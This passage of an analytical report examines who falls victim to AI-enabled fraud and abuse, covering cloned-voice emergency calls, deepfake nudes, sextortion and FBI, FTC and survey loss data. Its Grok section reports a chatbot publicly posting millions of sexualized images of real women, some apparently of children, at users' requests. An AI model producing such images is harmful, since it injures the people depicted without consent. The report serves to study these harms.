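Cognitive decline probably explains some losses, but it is a poor general explanation of why people respond to emergency calls. A healthy grandparent who believes a grandchild is in jail has a good reason to act quickly. The FTC found that in 2024, after adjusting for the size of each group, older adults reported losing money to fraud less often than younger adults, and that 74% of older adults' fraud reports mentioned no loss. Older people may be more willing to report a failed attempt, but these figures don't support the idea that they are generally easier to deceive.

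The FINRA Foundation (2025), a charity linked to the regulator of American stockbrokers, applies the same theory but looks for guardians among the people around a potential victim. It counts living alone, having little social contact and rarely asking for advice about money as signs that a person lacks a guardian. This fits family emergency calls better, since other relatives could stop the payment. For example, a grandmother who lives with her daughter can ask her where the grandson is. Agencies can use the law to punish an offender later, but they are seldom involved during the call.

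Older people seemed to be at greater risk from this fraud in 2023, when the FTC found them 53% more likely than younger adults to report losing money to someone posing as a friend or relative. In the 2024 data, the FTC singled out four frauds that affected older people disproportionately. This fraud was not among them, even though one with a gap of only 36% was. Either the gap between age groups had narrowed or the fraud was too uncommon to appear among the leading types.

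### Whether cheap voices have widened the range of victims

These calls give little support to the prediction that more victims will be people with neither wealth nor fame. Scammers can now copy a private person's voice as easily as a president's, which changes who can be imitated. But the people who lose money to these calls were already ordinary grandparents before voice cloning, and no series of complaint data shows that there are many more of them now.

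The prediction that attacks will concentrate on the most susceptible people fits family emergency calls better than phishing, because each call still takes research or a person's time. The higher risk among older people in 2023 is consistent with this prediction, as is the choice of story, which works best on someone who loves the supposed caller and has nobody nearby to ask. Neither agency has published figures on how many victims had lost money to fraud before, so the more specific claim about repeat victims remains untested.

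The work of matching a voice to a family has probably limited the spread of cloned calls more than the difficulty of collecting the money. Collection may still be part of the reason, because a victim can send cash only once the offender has an address or a courier to receive it, and arranging that is worthwhile for $9,000 but hardly for $200. Gift cards require neither, and by 2024 they were the most common way for older people to pay someone posing as a friend or relative. If collection were the main obstacle, gift cards should have let these calls spread to people with much less to lose, and there is no clear sign of that.

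## Sexual image abuse, harassment and sextortion

Most people who make a fake sexual image of someone take no money from that person. They may want sexual gratification, revenge or the admiration of their friends. Herley's model covers only crimes for profit, so it fits these offences poorly.

The break-even formula can still show why cheap tools matter if V is the image's worth to its maker and the cash-out cost is zero. The success rate is close to one, because a fake image needs no response from the person it shows, who may never learn that it exists. The formula then simplifies to V* = c, so someone will make the image if they value it more than the money, time and risk involved. Only people with strong motives made convincing fakes when each one took hours of skilled work, but a passing impulse can be enough when it takes a minute and a few cents.

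The few offenders researchers have questioned fit this description. The American child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Only 24 (2%) said they had used technology to make a realistic fake nude of somebody else. One did it on a dare, one because he was aroused, and one to take revenge on a bully. A 15-year-old boy wanted "to see what it would look like". Most had found the software on social media or through a search engine. The group is too small to show how common each motive is, and other respondents may have hidden what they had done. Still, few teenagers would have done hours of technical work to make such an image on a dare or out of brief curiosity.

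### Why the first known victims were famous

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. Deeptrace, a company that tracked manipulated videos, reported in 2019 that nearly all the sexual deepfakes it had found showed women, most of them entertainers. Few people were involved in making them. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites figures showing that deepfake communities had about 100,000 members on 13 platforms in 2019.

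Early face-swapping software needed skill and many pictures of the target, so people who were photographed often were easier targets. The size of the audience probably mattered too. Suppose a video took ten hours to make and the maker valued that time at $5 an hour, for a total cost of $50. If each viewer was worth ten cents to the maker, in money or reputation, the video needed 500 viewers to cover that cost. A video of a well-known singer could attract that many, but one of a classmate could not. If the video cost six cents to make, one viewer would be enough, and that viewer could be the maker. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why cheaper production would shift attention from people whom many strangers want to see to people who interest only one person.

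Public collections also gave a distorted picture of who the victims were. The best-known forum for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to academic research cited in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The forum's rules allowed only videos of celebrities, so its collection understated the risk to ordinary women and left out images that men made of colleagues and showed to a few friends.

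### From twenty photographs to one

Nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude or sexual image, removed most of the early obstacles. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes two studies from 2025 that show how. Hawkins and colleagues examined image models that people had adapted to depict a particular person and then shared online. Adapting a model took as few as 20 clear photographs, which are easier to find for an actress than for a neighbour. Gibson and colleagues audited 20 commercial nudification websites, which needed only one photograph and almost no skill, and some charged as little as six cents an image.

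Cui and colleagues then studied a section of the anonymous message board 4chan where users ask others to make such images. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos, of which 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. Of the 16,876 requests, 75% were for images of non-celebrities. Because the researchers counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, most of the non-celebrities were probably little known.

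Cui and colleagues' claim of a large shift toward non-celebrity targets is based on an unsound comparison. Non-celebrities made up only 4.7% of targets in earlier research, but that figure comes from a site that allowed only celebrities. The 75% may also partly reflect producers' rules. Six of the ten most active producers started threads with conditions for requests, and some accepted only private individuals.

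Ordinary people appeared in 60% of the videos but 53% of the images, even though a video can cost about 17 times as much to generate. If price alone decided who became a victim, ordinary people should appear more often in the images, because the lower cost makes it easier to justify content that only one person wants to see. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of photographs needed. A video can start from a single photograph of anyone, whereas many images came from shared models, and nearly all the sexual models built to depict one person depicted a female celebrity. At these prices, the number of photographs an offender needs may affect who becomes a victim more than the cost of each image or video does.

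Most requests seem to have gone unanswered. The researchers could match only 22.6% of them to a fake of the same person, although their face-matching software probably missed some. The other requesters had asked strangers for free fakes, when a website might have made one for six cents. Many of them were probably not very determined, or did not want a payment to identify them.

Sixty-one users who posted under a name produced about a fifth of all the items. They seemed to want recognition, and some used their free work to advertise paid commissions on other platforms. The profit model applies to these producers and to the nudification websites, but their income comes from customers, so the victim's own money is irrelevant.

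### The Grok episode

Before late 2025, an offender usually had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image and then post it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, reduced these four steps to one. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

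Grok gained the ability to edit images in December 2025. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company owns X and Grok, shared a picture the chatbot had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting that day, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues used AI models to sort 525,000 of them and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

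The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, produced a higher estimate of about three million sexualized images. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualized, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports, and it included any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. An estimated 23,000 of the three million showed children, but that number is based on 101 images in the sample and could easily be a fifth too high or too low. At least one person pictured, Musk, clearly didn't mind, and neither estimate establishes how many of the others objected or would have.

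A fall in cost does not fully explain the surge, because the images were free both before and after Musk's post. His post probably made many people aware of the feature and made using it look like a joke. On 8 January X restricted image generation to paying users, and the number of images dropped significantly. This again suggests that many users had weak motives, although some may have stopped because paying would make them easier to trace.

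The best data on the victims come from the period after X tightened its rules. Fontana and colleagues sampled two million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, and analysed about 50,000 in which it made an image. In about 3% of these, Grok sexualized a real person at a user's request. This figure isn't comparable with the estimates for January, which did not depend on what the user asked for. It may also be too low, because the images in another 1,436 conversations were no longer available, and X may have removed some of them. If all of those conversations were abusive, the share would be almost 6%.

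About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be female. Content creators were 25% of the targets, celebrities 24% and private individuals 23%, and the rest were mostly adult performers, politicians and other public figures. Private individuals were a much smaller share than on 4chan, probably in part because a request to Grok on X appears under the user's account, where a classmate or colleague could see it. X's restrictions in January did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could make sexual images in private. Outside researchers can't count those images, and someone who wanted one of an acquaintance would have had good reason to make it there.

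### What victims report in surveys

Surveys can include people whose images never appeared in public, as long as they know the images exist. Umbach, Henry and Beard surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023 for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025). Thorn followed its 2024 survey with another in late 2025, asking 657 American teenagers about fake nudes for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) draws on household surveys of about 1,000 children who use the internet in each of 11 countries.

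| Survey | People asked | What they reported | All | Women and girls | Men and boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, 2023 | Adults, ten countries | Digitally altered nude or sexual image, since age 18 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 9.4% |
| Thorn, 2024 | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Deepfake nude, ever | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Thorn, 2024 | Americans aged 18 to 20 | Deepfake nude, ever | 8% | 10% | 6% |
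| Thorn, 2025 | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Deepfake nude, ever | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| UNICEF, published 2026 | Children aged 12 to 17, 11 countries | Sexually explicit deepfake, past year | Up to 4%, by country | Not given | Not given |

The wording of the question makes a large difference, so the following figures can't be joined into a trend. Umbach and colleagues' 8.0% covers any digital alteration, which could include crude edits made with ordinary photo software. In a 2024 article with other colleagues, Umbach reported that only 1.2% of respondents said someone had made a deepfake of them. *Behind the Deepfake* describes a survey by Flynn and colleagues, published in 2022, that combined deepfakes with other altered images. In that survey, 11.3% reported that someone had created such an image of them, before today's image generators were widely available.

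The share of teenagers who answered yes to the same question in Thorn's two surveys fell from 6% to 4%. The true rate probably did not fall, because the question was whether it had ever happened, and most people who were teenagers in autumn 2024 were still teenagers a year later. The percentages represent only about 43 and 26 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

UNICEF's evidence is stronger because its surveys aimed to represent each country's children, whereas Thorn's respondents came from panels of people who sign up to take surveys. UNICEF estimates that at least 1.2 million children in the 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in a single year. In the worst-affected countries, the one-year rate was one child in 25, about the same as the share of Thorn's 2025 respondents who said it had ever happened to them.

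The surveys show that the public collections were misleading about who the victims were. By 2023, most victims were probably neither rich nor famous. If 1.2% of American adults had been victims that year, that would be about three million people. Even if nine in ten of them were mistaken about being victims, the remaining 300,000 would far outnumber the 3,800 people on the largest forum.

This evidence supports the prediction that cheaper attacks will reach more people who are neither rich nor famous, and it does so more strongly than the evidence on phishing or voice cloning. Many ordinary people are already victims, and the mechanism is clear: attackers now need only one photograph where they once needed twenty. But no one has asked comparable samples the same question often enough to measure whether the number of victims is growing, as the prediction says it will.

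### Why men report as many fake images as women

Men and boys report fake sexual images about as often as women and girls, or more often. This is surprising because women are about four-fifths of the people Grok users targeted. Similarly, of the 24 young people who admitted to Thorn that they had made such images, 74% had made images of a girl or woman and 25% of a boy or man.

Surveys and image counts may differ partly because surveys count victims rather than pictures. If a boy's friends make one picture of him as a joke and a girl's classmates make fifty of her, a survey counts one victim each, while an image count gives the girl fifty times the weight. The boy is also more likely to know about his picture, and so be able to report it in a survey, if his friends showed it to him. Someone who makes an image for sexual gratification has good reason to hide it from the person it shows.

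Some of Umbach and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their survey also covered real sexual images that someone had taken, stolen, shared or threatened to share. About 22% of both men and women had experienced at least one of these abuses or had an image digitally altered. Men were more likely than women to call the experience funny or flattering, or to say they were fine with it. Women were 69% more likely than men to report harm to their mental health, and twice as likely to say the same person had abused them in other ways.

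False answers could also distort the results when an experience is rare. If 2% of boys and 2% of girls had really been victims, and another 3% of boys ticked "yes" for fun, the survey would produce the rates Thorn found in 2025, 5% for boys and 2% for girls. Thorn removed careless respondents and suspected bots, but such checks can't catch every joke answer. In its 2024 survey, the rate was highest, at 10%, among boys aged 13 and 14 (about 15 boys) and women aged 18 to 20. There is less reason to doubt the women's answers.

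Which sex is more likely to report image abuse also varies by country. South Korean women were 1.77 times as likely as South Korean men to report some form of it, whereas in Belgium men were 1.39 times as likely as women. A forecast based on one country's ratio could therefore be badly wrong in another.

Age differences are clearer. About a third of adults under 35 had experienced some form of image abuse, compared with 13% to 14% of those aged 50 and over. Older adults have had more years in which it could happen, so the gap in current risk is probably wider. LGBTQ+ adults were nearly twice as likely as others to have been victims (38.5% compared with 20.5%). These figures cover all the kinds of image abuse in the survey, and fake images may not follow the same pattern.

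### Whether victims know the offender

The prediction was that offenders with personal motives would mostly target people they already knew. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, most victims of image abuse did know the offender, and almost half named a current or former partner. But these figures cover each victim's most significant experience, which was often the sharing or theft of a real image. Partners are the people most likely to have real images, or to have had the chance to take them.

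An offender can make a fake from a photograph on a school website or in a colleague's holiday posts, without ever having been close to the victim. If the predicted pattern holds, offenders should still target people they know, but fewer victims should be partners and more should be classmates, colleagues and neighbours.

There is some evidence of this in schools. In Thorn's 2023 survey of 1,040 American children aged 9 to 17, 11% believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and another 10% preferred not to say. A whole school can know about one incident, so the 11% is not the share of children who were victims. In Thorn's 2024 survey, about a third of the 45 teenage victims had reported the person responsible to their school, which suggests that the person was often another pupil. In The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024),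 a vice president of RAINN, which runs a hotline for victims of sexual violence, described a significant rise in calls from children about fake nudes but gave no numbers.

Evidence about adults is less direct. The people in the 4chan requests were mostly not famous. Cui and colleagues infer from this that users mainly targeted people in their own social circles, but that does not follow, because a stranger with 300 followers is also not famous. Some producers did ask requesters to name the woman and explain how they knew her, so at least some requests were for pictures of acquaintances. There also seems to be a market for such pictures. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes.

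On X itself, by contrast, more than three-quarters of the people Grok users sexualized were public figures of some kind, whom most users had presumably never met. The prediction should therefore be narrowed to people who act out of revenge or on a dare, since they need a victim they know. Someone who wants sexual gratification can choose anyone whose picture appeals to them. The best test would be to ask victims of fake images in particular how they knew the offender, but no survey has done so.

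### Sextortion

Sextortion means demanding money, images or acts under threat of releasing sexual images, real or fake. Researchers often count it with other image abuse. For example, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) uses one term for making fake intimate images, distributing them, and threatening to do either for financial gain. When offenders want money, the profit model applies again, so their victims should differ from those of offenders with a grudge.

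The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025. The table shows those that gave the victim's age.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20 to 29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30 to 39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40 to 49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50 to 59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
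| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

People in their twenties filed 3.6 times as many sextortion complaints as people aged 60 and over, although there are far fewer of them in the population. Sextortion made up 36% of complaints the FBI received from people under 20, but only 3% of those from people aged 60 and over. The average loss, however, rises with every age group. People aged 60 and over filed less than a tenth of sextortion complaints but reported a third of the losses.

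Offenders seem to approach whoever is easy to reach and frighten, then take what that person can pay, as Herley's model predicts when an attempt costs little. If they looked mainly for wealth, they would concentrate on older people. The averages in the table include people who paid nothing, so those who paid lost more than it suggests. Some of the larger losses among older people may come from long romance frauds that ended in a threat.

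Offenders who extort children often demand something other than money. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 4% of minors said someone had threatened to release a sexual image of them to make them do something. Of these victims, 36% said the offender wanted more sexual images, 16% said money, and 14% said the offender wanted them to stay in or return to a relationship. The last group must have known the offender, unlike most victims of strangers who extort for money. These percentages are rough because they are based on fewer than 50 victims.

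Neither sex is clearly at greater risk. In Thorn's survey, girls and boys were equally likely to report sextortion, at 4% of all minors and 6% of teenagers. In Umbach and colleagues' survey of adults, women were about 14% less likely than men to say someone had threatened to release an image. The FBI's table does not divide complaints by sex. Thorn found a higher rate among LGBTQ+ minors (13%, compared with 3% of other minors), but it surveyed only 80 LGBTQ+ minors. A threat may work better on someone who has not told their family about their sexuality.

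Fake images could greatly increase the number of people offenders can threaten. According to the FBI, most sextortion cases begin when the victim believes they are talking to someone their own age or someone offering something of value. Before making a threat, the offender has to persuade the victim to send a picture. Most people never do, and only 9% of minors in Thorn's survey had ever shared a nude image of themselves. An offender who can make a convincing fake from a profile photograph does not need that picture, and so can also threaten people who have never shared one.

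Nobody knows how often sextortion involves fake images. Neither Thorn's question nor the FBI's table separates them from real ones. The FBI says that in some cases the first contact is a threat from someone who claims to already have a revealing picture. That person could have a fake, a stolen image or no image at all. Thorn's figures don't show a rise in sextortion, with 6% of minors reporting it in 2023 and 4% in 2025, although the later question defined a sexual image slightly more narrowly.

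Fakes that are easy to make might also weaken threats, because a victim can now claim that a real picture is fake, but young people seem to doubt that this would protect them. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 84% thought that fake nudes harm the person shown, and a quarter of those said this was because viewers believe the images are real. A 15-year-old girl said the person has no way to prove that they are fake.

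Most sextortion complaints come from people under 30 who report small losses. This pattern fits the prediction that victims will increasingly be people who are neither rich nor famous, but it is weak evidence that AI has widened the range of victims, because offenders can extort such people using real pictures and no AI.

### Other harassment, and women in public life

Harassers can also use AI to write abusive messages in bulk or to run accounts that pose as the victim. There seem to be no reliable counts of either. The FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment and stalking in 2025, with losses of $27.7 million, but the total does not show how many involved AI.

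Surveys of young people show no surge. The share of American minors who said that someone had bullied them online or made them uncomfortable fell from 50% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to Thorn. The question does not mention AI. It also covers anything that has ever happened to them, and several other lifetime figures in the same survey fell by similar amounts, so the two years' samples probably differed.

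Lower costs should affect this kind of harassment differently from fraud. A fraudster who can write a thousand messages for the price of one will send them to a thousand people, while someone with a grudge against one woman would more likely send them all to her. Automation would then make the abuse of each victim worse without adding many victims. A survey that records only whether a person has ever experienced harassment would miss this change.

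The exception is anyone whom large numbers of strangers resent. A politician or journalist may have thousands of critics who would never spend an evening attacking her but might spend ten seconds doing it. The Grok episode is the best evidence of this so far. Its users sexualized women in politics, including Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and Kamala Harris, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Fontana and colleagues also found politicians among the targets in February and March. Nobody has compared the requests about female politicians with those about actresses or male politicians, so it is hard to tell whether these users wanted to humiliate the women for their politics or targeted them because they were famous.

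## Who is harmed, by age, income and size of loss

Which group online fraud harms most depends on how harm is measured. Adults of every age fall victim at about the same rate, but people over 60 lose much of the money, and most of that is lost by the few who lose $100,000 or more. Hardship is most common in households with below-average incomes, even though the typical victim loses only a few hundred dollars. In sextortion, people in their twenties file the most complaints, but people over 60 lose the most money.

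### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The table divides them by the age of the person who complained.

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20 to 29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30 to 39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
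| 40 to 49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50 to 59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |
| Not given | About 218,800 | About $4.1 billion | $18,900 |

People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints and bore 37% of losses. Both figures are probably too low, because more than a fifth of complainants gave no age. Among complainants who gave their age, those 60 and over filed 25% of complaints and bore 46% of losses.

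Older people stand out for how much they lose. The average loss rises with every age group, as would happen if fraudsters took whatever each victim had, because savings build up over a working life. Some of the money belonged to employers, though. Business email compromise accounts for $568 million of older people's losses, and the FBI does not separate those who complained on behalf of a company. Older people filed about 30% more complaints than people in their thirties, but there are nearly twice as many of them, so they do not complain unusually often.

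Older people's losses rose 59% in a year and their complaints rose 37%, so their average loss per complaint went up by about 16%. For everyone else, including people who gave no age, complaints and losses both grew by 12% or 13%, so the average hardly changed. A change in how many older people stated their age could explain part of this difference. Some press accounts confuse the two figures for older people; HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, for example, gives 37% as the rise in losses.

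Older people's average loss rose from about $33,000 in 2024 to $38,500 in 2025, when losses are divided by all complaints, including those from people who lost nothing. AARP's *Older Americans recognize fraud as costly but still underestimate the losses* gives a 2024 average of $83,000, but that figure was calculated differently, so comparing it with the 2025 average would wrongly suggest a steep fall.

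### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of them (14%) and lost $352 million (39% of the total). Their average loss in these complaints was about $112,000, nearly three times the average across all the complaints they filed. The FBI has not published totals for AI-related complaints in any other year.

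Older people's 39% share of AI-tagged losses is about what the mix of crimes would produce, so it does not show that AI helps offenders take more from them. Investment fraud, whose victims tend to lose very large sums, accounts for 71% of AI-tagged losses but only 41% of all losses. Older people bore 41% of all investment losses, with or without AI. Within investment fraud, the average loss in AI-tagged complaints is about $145,000, not far above the $118,000 for investment complaints in general.

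Older people's complaints refer to AI less often than other people's (1.6% compared with 2.4%). The AI tag depends on what the victim noticed and chose to write down, which may vary with age. Offenders may use AI less against older people, but the figures would look the same if offenders used it equally at every age and older victims noticed it two-thirds as often.

The tag can also include too much, because any reference to AI counts. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme would presumably qualify even if a person wrote every message. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the AI-tagged complaints, although these account for 89% of the losses.

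The FBI compares the $632 million in investment fraud losses tagged as involving AI with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the gap would be just as wide if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI. Gressel and colleagues' interviews are better evidence, since all the scam-compound insiders they spoke to from late 2024 used ChatGPT at work.

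Estimates based on the tag have the same faults. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. That estimate and the federation's $148 billion estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the corresponding FBI total. The federation seems to have multiplied both totals by the same factor, which assumes that victims of AI-enabled fraud always recognize the AI.

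### What surveys find

Surveys can reach people who never file a complaint. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup asked a representative sample of 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026 whether anyone had deceived them into losing money in 2025. About 6% said yes, or some 15 million people, and another 4% said it had happened to someone else in their household. Gallup worked with the Stop Scams Alliance, which brings together technology, telecommunications and finance companies.

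The victimization rate was similar at all ages but varied by education, race and ethnicity, and income. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) gives rates of 7% for adults without a bachelor's degree and 4% for those with one. The rate was 5% among white adults, 8% among Black adults and 9% among Hispanic adults. People in poorer households also reported scams slightly more often. These differences do little to identify victims, because 93% of adults without a degree lost nothing, and Gallup calls demographic characteristics a poor predictor.

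The median loss was $500, and the middle half of losses ran from $125 to $2,000. The mean was much higher, at $5,578, because some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars.

Gallup also found that respondents thought 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. Only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI carry the AI tag. Much of this gap is probably because Gallup asked directly about AI, while the FBI tags complaints in which people bring it up. The 12% is based on 472 scams, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 15%.

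The Understanding America Survey seems to contradict Gallup's survey. *A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025), which analysed the data for the Aspen Institute, a US policy organization, found that a third of adults had experienced fraud or a scam within a year.

| | Gallup | Bera |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 5,173 | 3,812 |
| Period covered | 2025 | 12 months before the winter of 2024–25 |
| What counted | Losing money through deception | Someone taking or trying to take money, by deception or without permission |
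| Share affected | 6% | 33% |
| Average loss | $5,578 | Nearly $2,400, after refunds |

The estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions. The Understanding America question covers failed attempts and unauthorized card payments, most of which Gallup left out. Bera puts the losses that victims never recovered at $42.7 billion. If the $2,400 average covers only victims with unrecovered losses, there were about 18 million of them, or 7% of adults, close to Gallup's 6%.

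Bera reports that people of different ages and incomes were equally likely to be victims, but the chart behind this claim shows only each group's share of all victims. People with incomes under $25,000 and people with incomes over $100,000 each make up about 27% of victims. The two groups were equally likely to be victims only if they are the same size, and far more American households have incomes over $100,000 than under $25,000. If the survey recorded household income, the poorest people were much more likely to be victims, which would agree with Gallup. The youngest adults make up 22% of victims but a larger share of the population, so their rate was probably slightly lower than that of other age groups.

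Studies disagree about whether poorer people are at greater risk. *Application of AI-based Models for Online Fraud Detection and Analysis* (2024) cites evidence of higher risk among people in the highest income bracket and among women aged 25 to 44. The income finding might reflect a definition of fraud that includes card fraud, since richer people have more cards and accounts for offenders to misuse.

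### Small losses that cause hardship

Twenty-one percent of Gallup's respondents said the scam caused their household severe financial hardship, and another 25% said it caused moderate hardship. Among households earning under $80,000, about the US median, the figures were 28% and 30%.

A loss of $500 can cause hardship because many people have no more than that to spare. Gallup cites a Federal Reserve estimate that 31% of adults could not cover an unexpected expense of more than $500 from savings. One woman in her sixties, who lost $100 to a fake job offer, said the money could have paid for a month's petrol and that her household still had to use food pantries. Among victims who got all their money back, 38% still reported moderate or severe hardship, some because they needed the money for food or fuel before the refund came.

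The harm can also go beyond money. *Application of AI-based Models for Online Fraud Detection and Analysis* describes a British study in which victims earning £20,000 or less, women, and people aged 65 and over were each more likely than victims in general to say that fraud had damaged their self-confidence.

Total losses are therefore a poor guide to suffering. Ten victims who each lose $500,000 and 10,000 victims who each lose $500 both add $5 million to the total. If only one in ten of the small losses caused severe hardship, half the rate Gallup found for all scams, 1,000 households would be in serious trouble, compared with at most ten among the large losses. AI lowers the break-even value of a scam, which makes it profitable to take small sums, and many of the people who lose them cannot afford the loss.

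### Why surveys and complaints disagree

Survey and complaint data match more closely on the number of victims than on the money lost. In the FBI's category of cyber-enabled fraud, which leaves out crimes such as hacking, people aged 60 and over filed 24% of complaints and people in their thirties filed 14%. The older group is larger, so the two groups filed complaints at nearly the same rate per person, much as Gallup found.

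The amounts differ because people seldom report small losses to the authorities. According to Gallup, victims reported 3% of scams that cost under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, 11% of those that cost $125 to $1,999, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Scams that cost $2,000 or more were about a quarter of those in the survey, but at these reporting rates they would make up about 44% of the scams reported to federal agencies. Complaint data therefore overstate the typical loss and give extra weight to older people because they have more to lose.

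Surveys have the opposite weakness because they miss the rare victims who lose the most. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 and over told the FBI that they had lost more than $100,000. Even if the true number were five times that, it would be only about one American adult in 4,300, so a survey of 5,173 adults would typically include about one of them. Whether the sample includes that person changes the average loss a great deal. Gallup estimates that scams cost Americans $68 billion in 2025, with a margin of error from $33 billion to $114 billion.

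People who still believe in a fake investment appear in neither kind of data.

In the Understanding America Survey, about 77% of people who had money taken told their financial institution or the company involved, and 8% told the police. Bera found that 23% of people in households with incomes under $50,000 felt blamed when they reported a loss, compared with 7% of those with $100,000 or more. So did 24% of adults under 35 and about 9% of those aged 75 and over. If blame discourages people from reporting again, official data will tend to miss poorer and younger victims.

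### Whether victims are shifting from companies to individuals

None of this shows whether the mix of victims has changed as AI has spread. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find out. It analyses 167 documented cases of fraud involving AI or deepfakes around the world between 2019 and 2025. The number of cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became publicly available, and the victims shifted from companies towards individuals. Losses also shifted towards individuals, but more slowly, with companies bearing most of them at first.

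Herley's model predicts this order, because the money stolen from a company could cover the cost of a convincing fake long before the money stolen from a household could. But a change in what journalists report could produce the same pattern. The 167 cases amount to about 24 a year worldwide, while the FBI received more than 22,000 AI-tagged complaints in one year. The pattern therefore depends heavily on which cases get documented, and most of those probably become known through the press.

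Suppose that households outnumber companies among the victims by 100 to one. In an early year there are ten company cases and 1,000 household cases, and in a later year there are 100 and 10,000. Journalists report half of the company cases in both years. They report almost none of the household cases in the early year but one in 100 in the later year, because readers have become interested in AI scams. A researcher relying on these reports would find five companies and hardly any households in the early year, and 50 companies and 100 households in the later one. Harm would seem to have shifted toward households, although the true ratio stayed the same.

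Collections of AI incidents are also hard to use for counting because some entries aren't incidents and a single entry can cover many crimes. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, includes a company's report on fraud trends (*AI-Driven Fraud and Phishing Attacks Surge Globally*, 2026) and a university expert's general warning (*AI Voice Cloning Used in Fraudulent Scams in Turkey*, 2025). One entry in the AI Incident Database, *China Targets AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scandals with New Crackdowns*, covers multiple prosecutions.

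Such collections also favour the kinds of AI that people notice. Compare the Cloud's *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes* attributes its figure to the AI Incident Database. The figure probably reflects what makes the news more than what fraudsters do, since a deepfake of a politician is far more newsworthy than a well-written email. Nawrocki (2026), in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes*, reports that the same database documented more than a hundred deepfake incidents in the three months to January 2026, many of them frauds. By comparison, 167 cases in seven years looks like a small and selective sample.

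Other sources confirm that individuals are now most of the victims, but they don't show that this is new. Business email compromise, the main fraud against companies, accounts for roughly 1% of AI-tagged complaints to the FBI and 3% of the losses. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted $897 million in deepfake fraud losses and attributes 40% of that to businesses. One $35 million bank transfer makes up about a tenth of the business total, so a few famous cases can change that share a lot.

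The prediction that more victims will be people with neither wealth nor fame therefore has moderate support. Most fraud victims are ordinary people who lose modest sums, and people without a degree lose money more often than graduates. But years before generative AI, Leukfeldt and Yar found no link between wealth and the risk of becoming a victim, so ordinary victims are not new. The 167 cases are the only evidence here of a shift, and changes in press coverage could explain much of that shift.

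### Whether the typical loss is falling

If AI mainly adds victims who lose small amounts, total losses should rise while the median loss falls. Totals have risen. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) cites FTC figures showing that losses among people aged 60 and over grew by 25% in a year, to five times their 2020 level.

Most of that growth came from very large losses. The number of older people who reported losing $100,000 or more rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025. They were 6% of older victims in 2025 but bore 70% of the losses, an average of about $310,000 each. If the average loss in this group was the same in 2020, the group accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase since then. Investment scams took $1.06 billion from older people in 2025, up 42% in a year, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud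 in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

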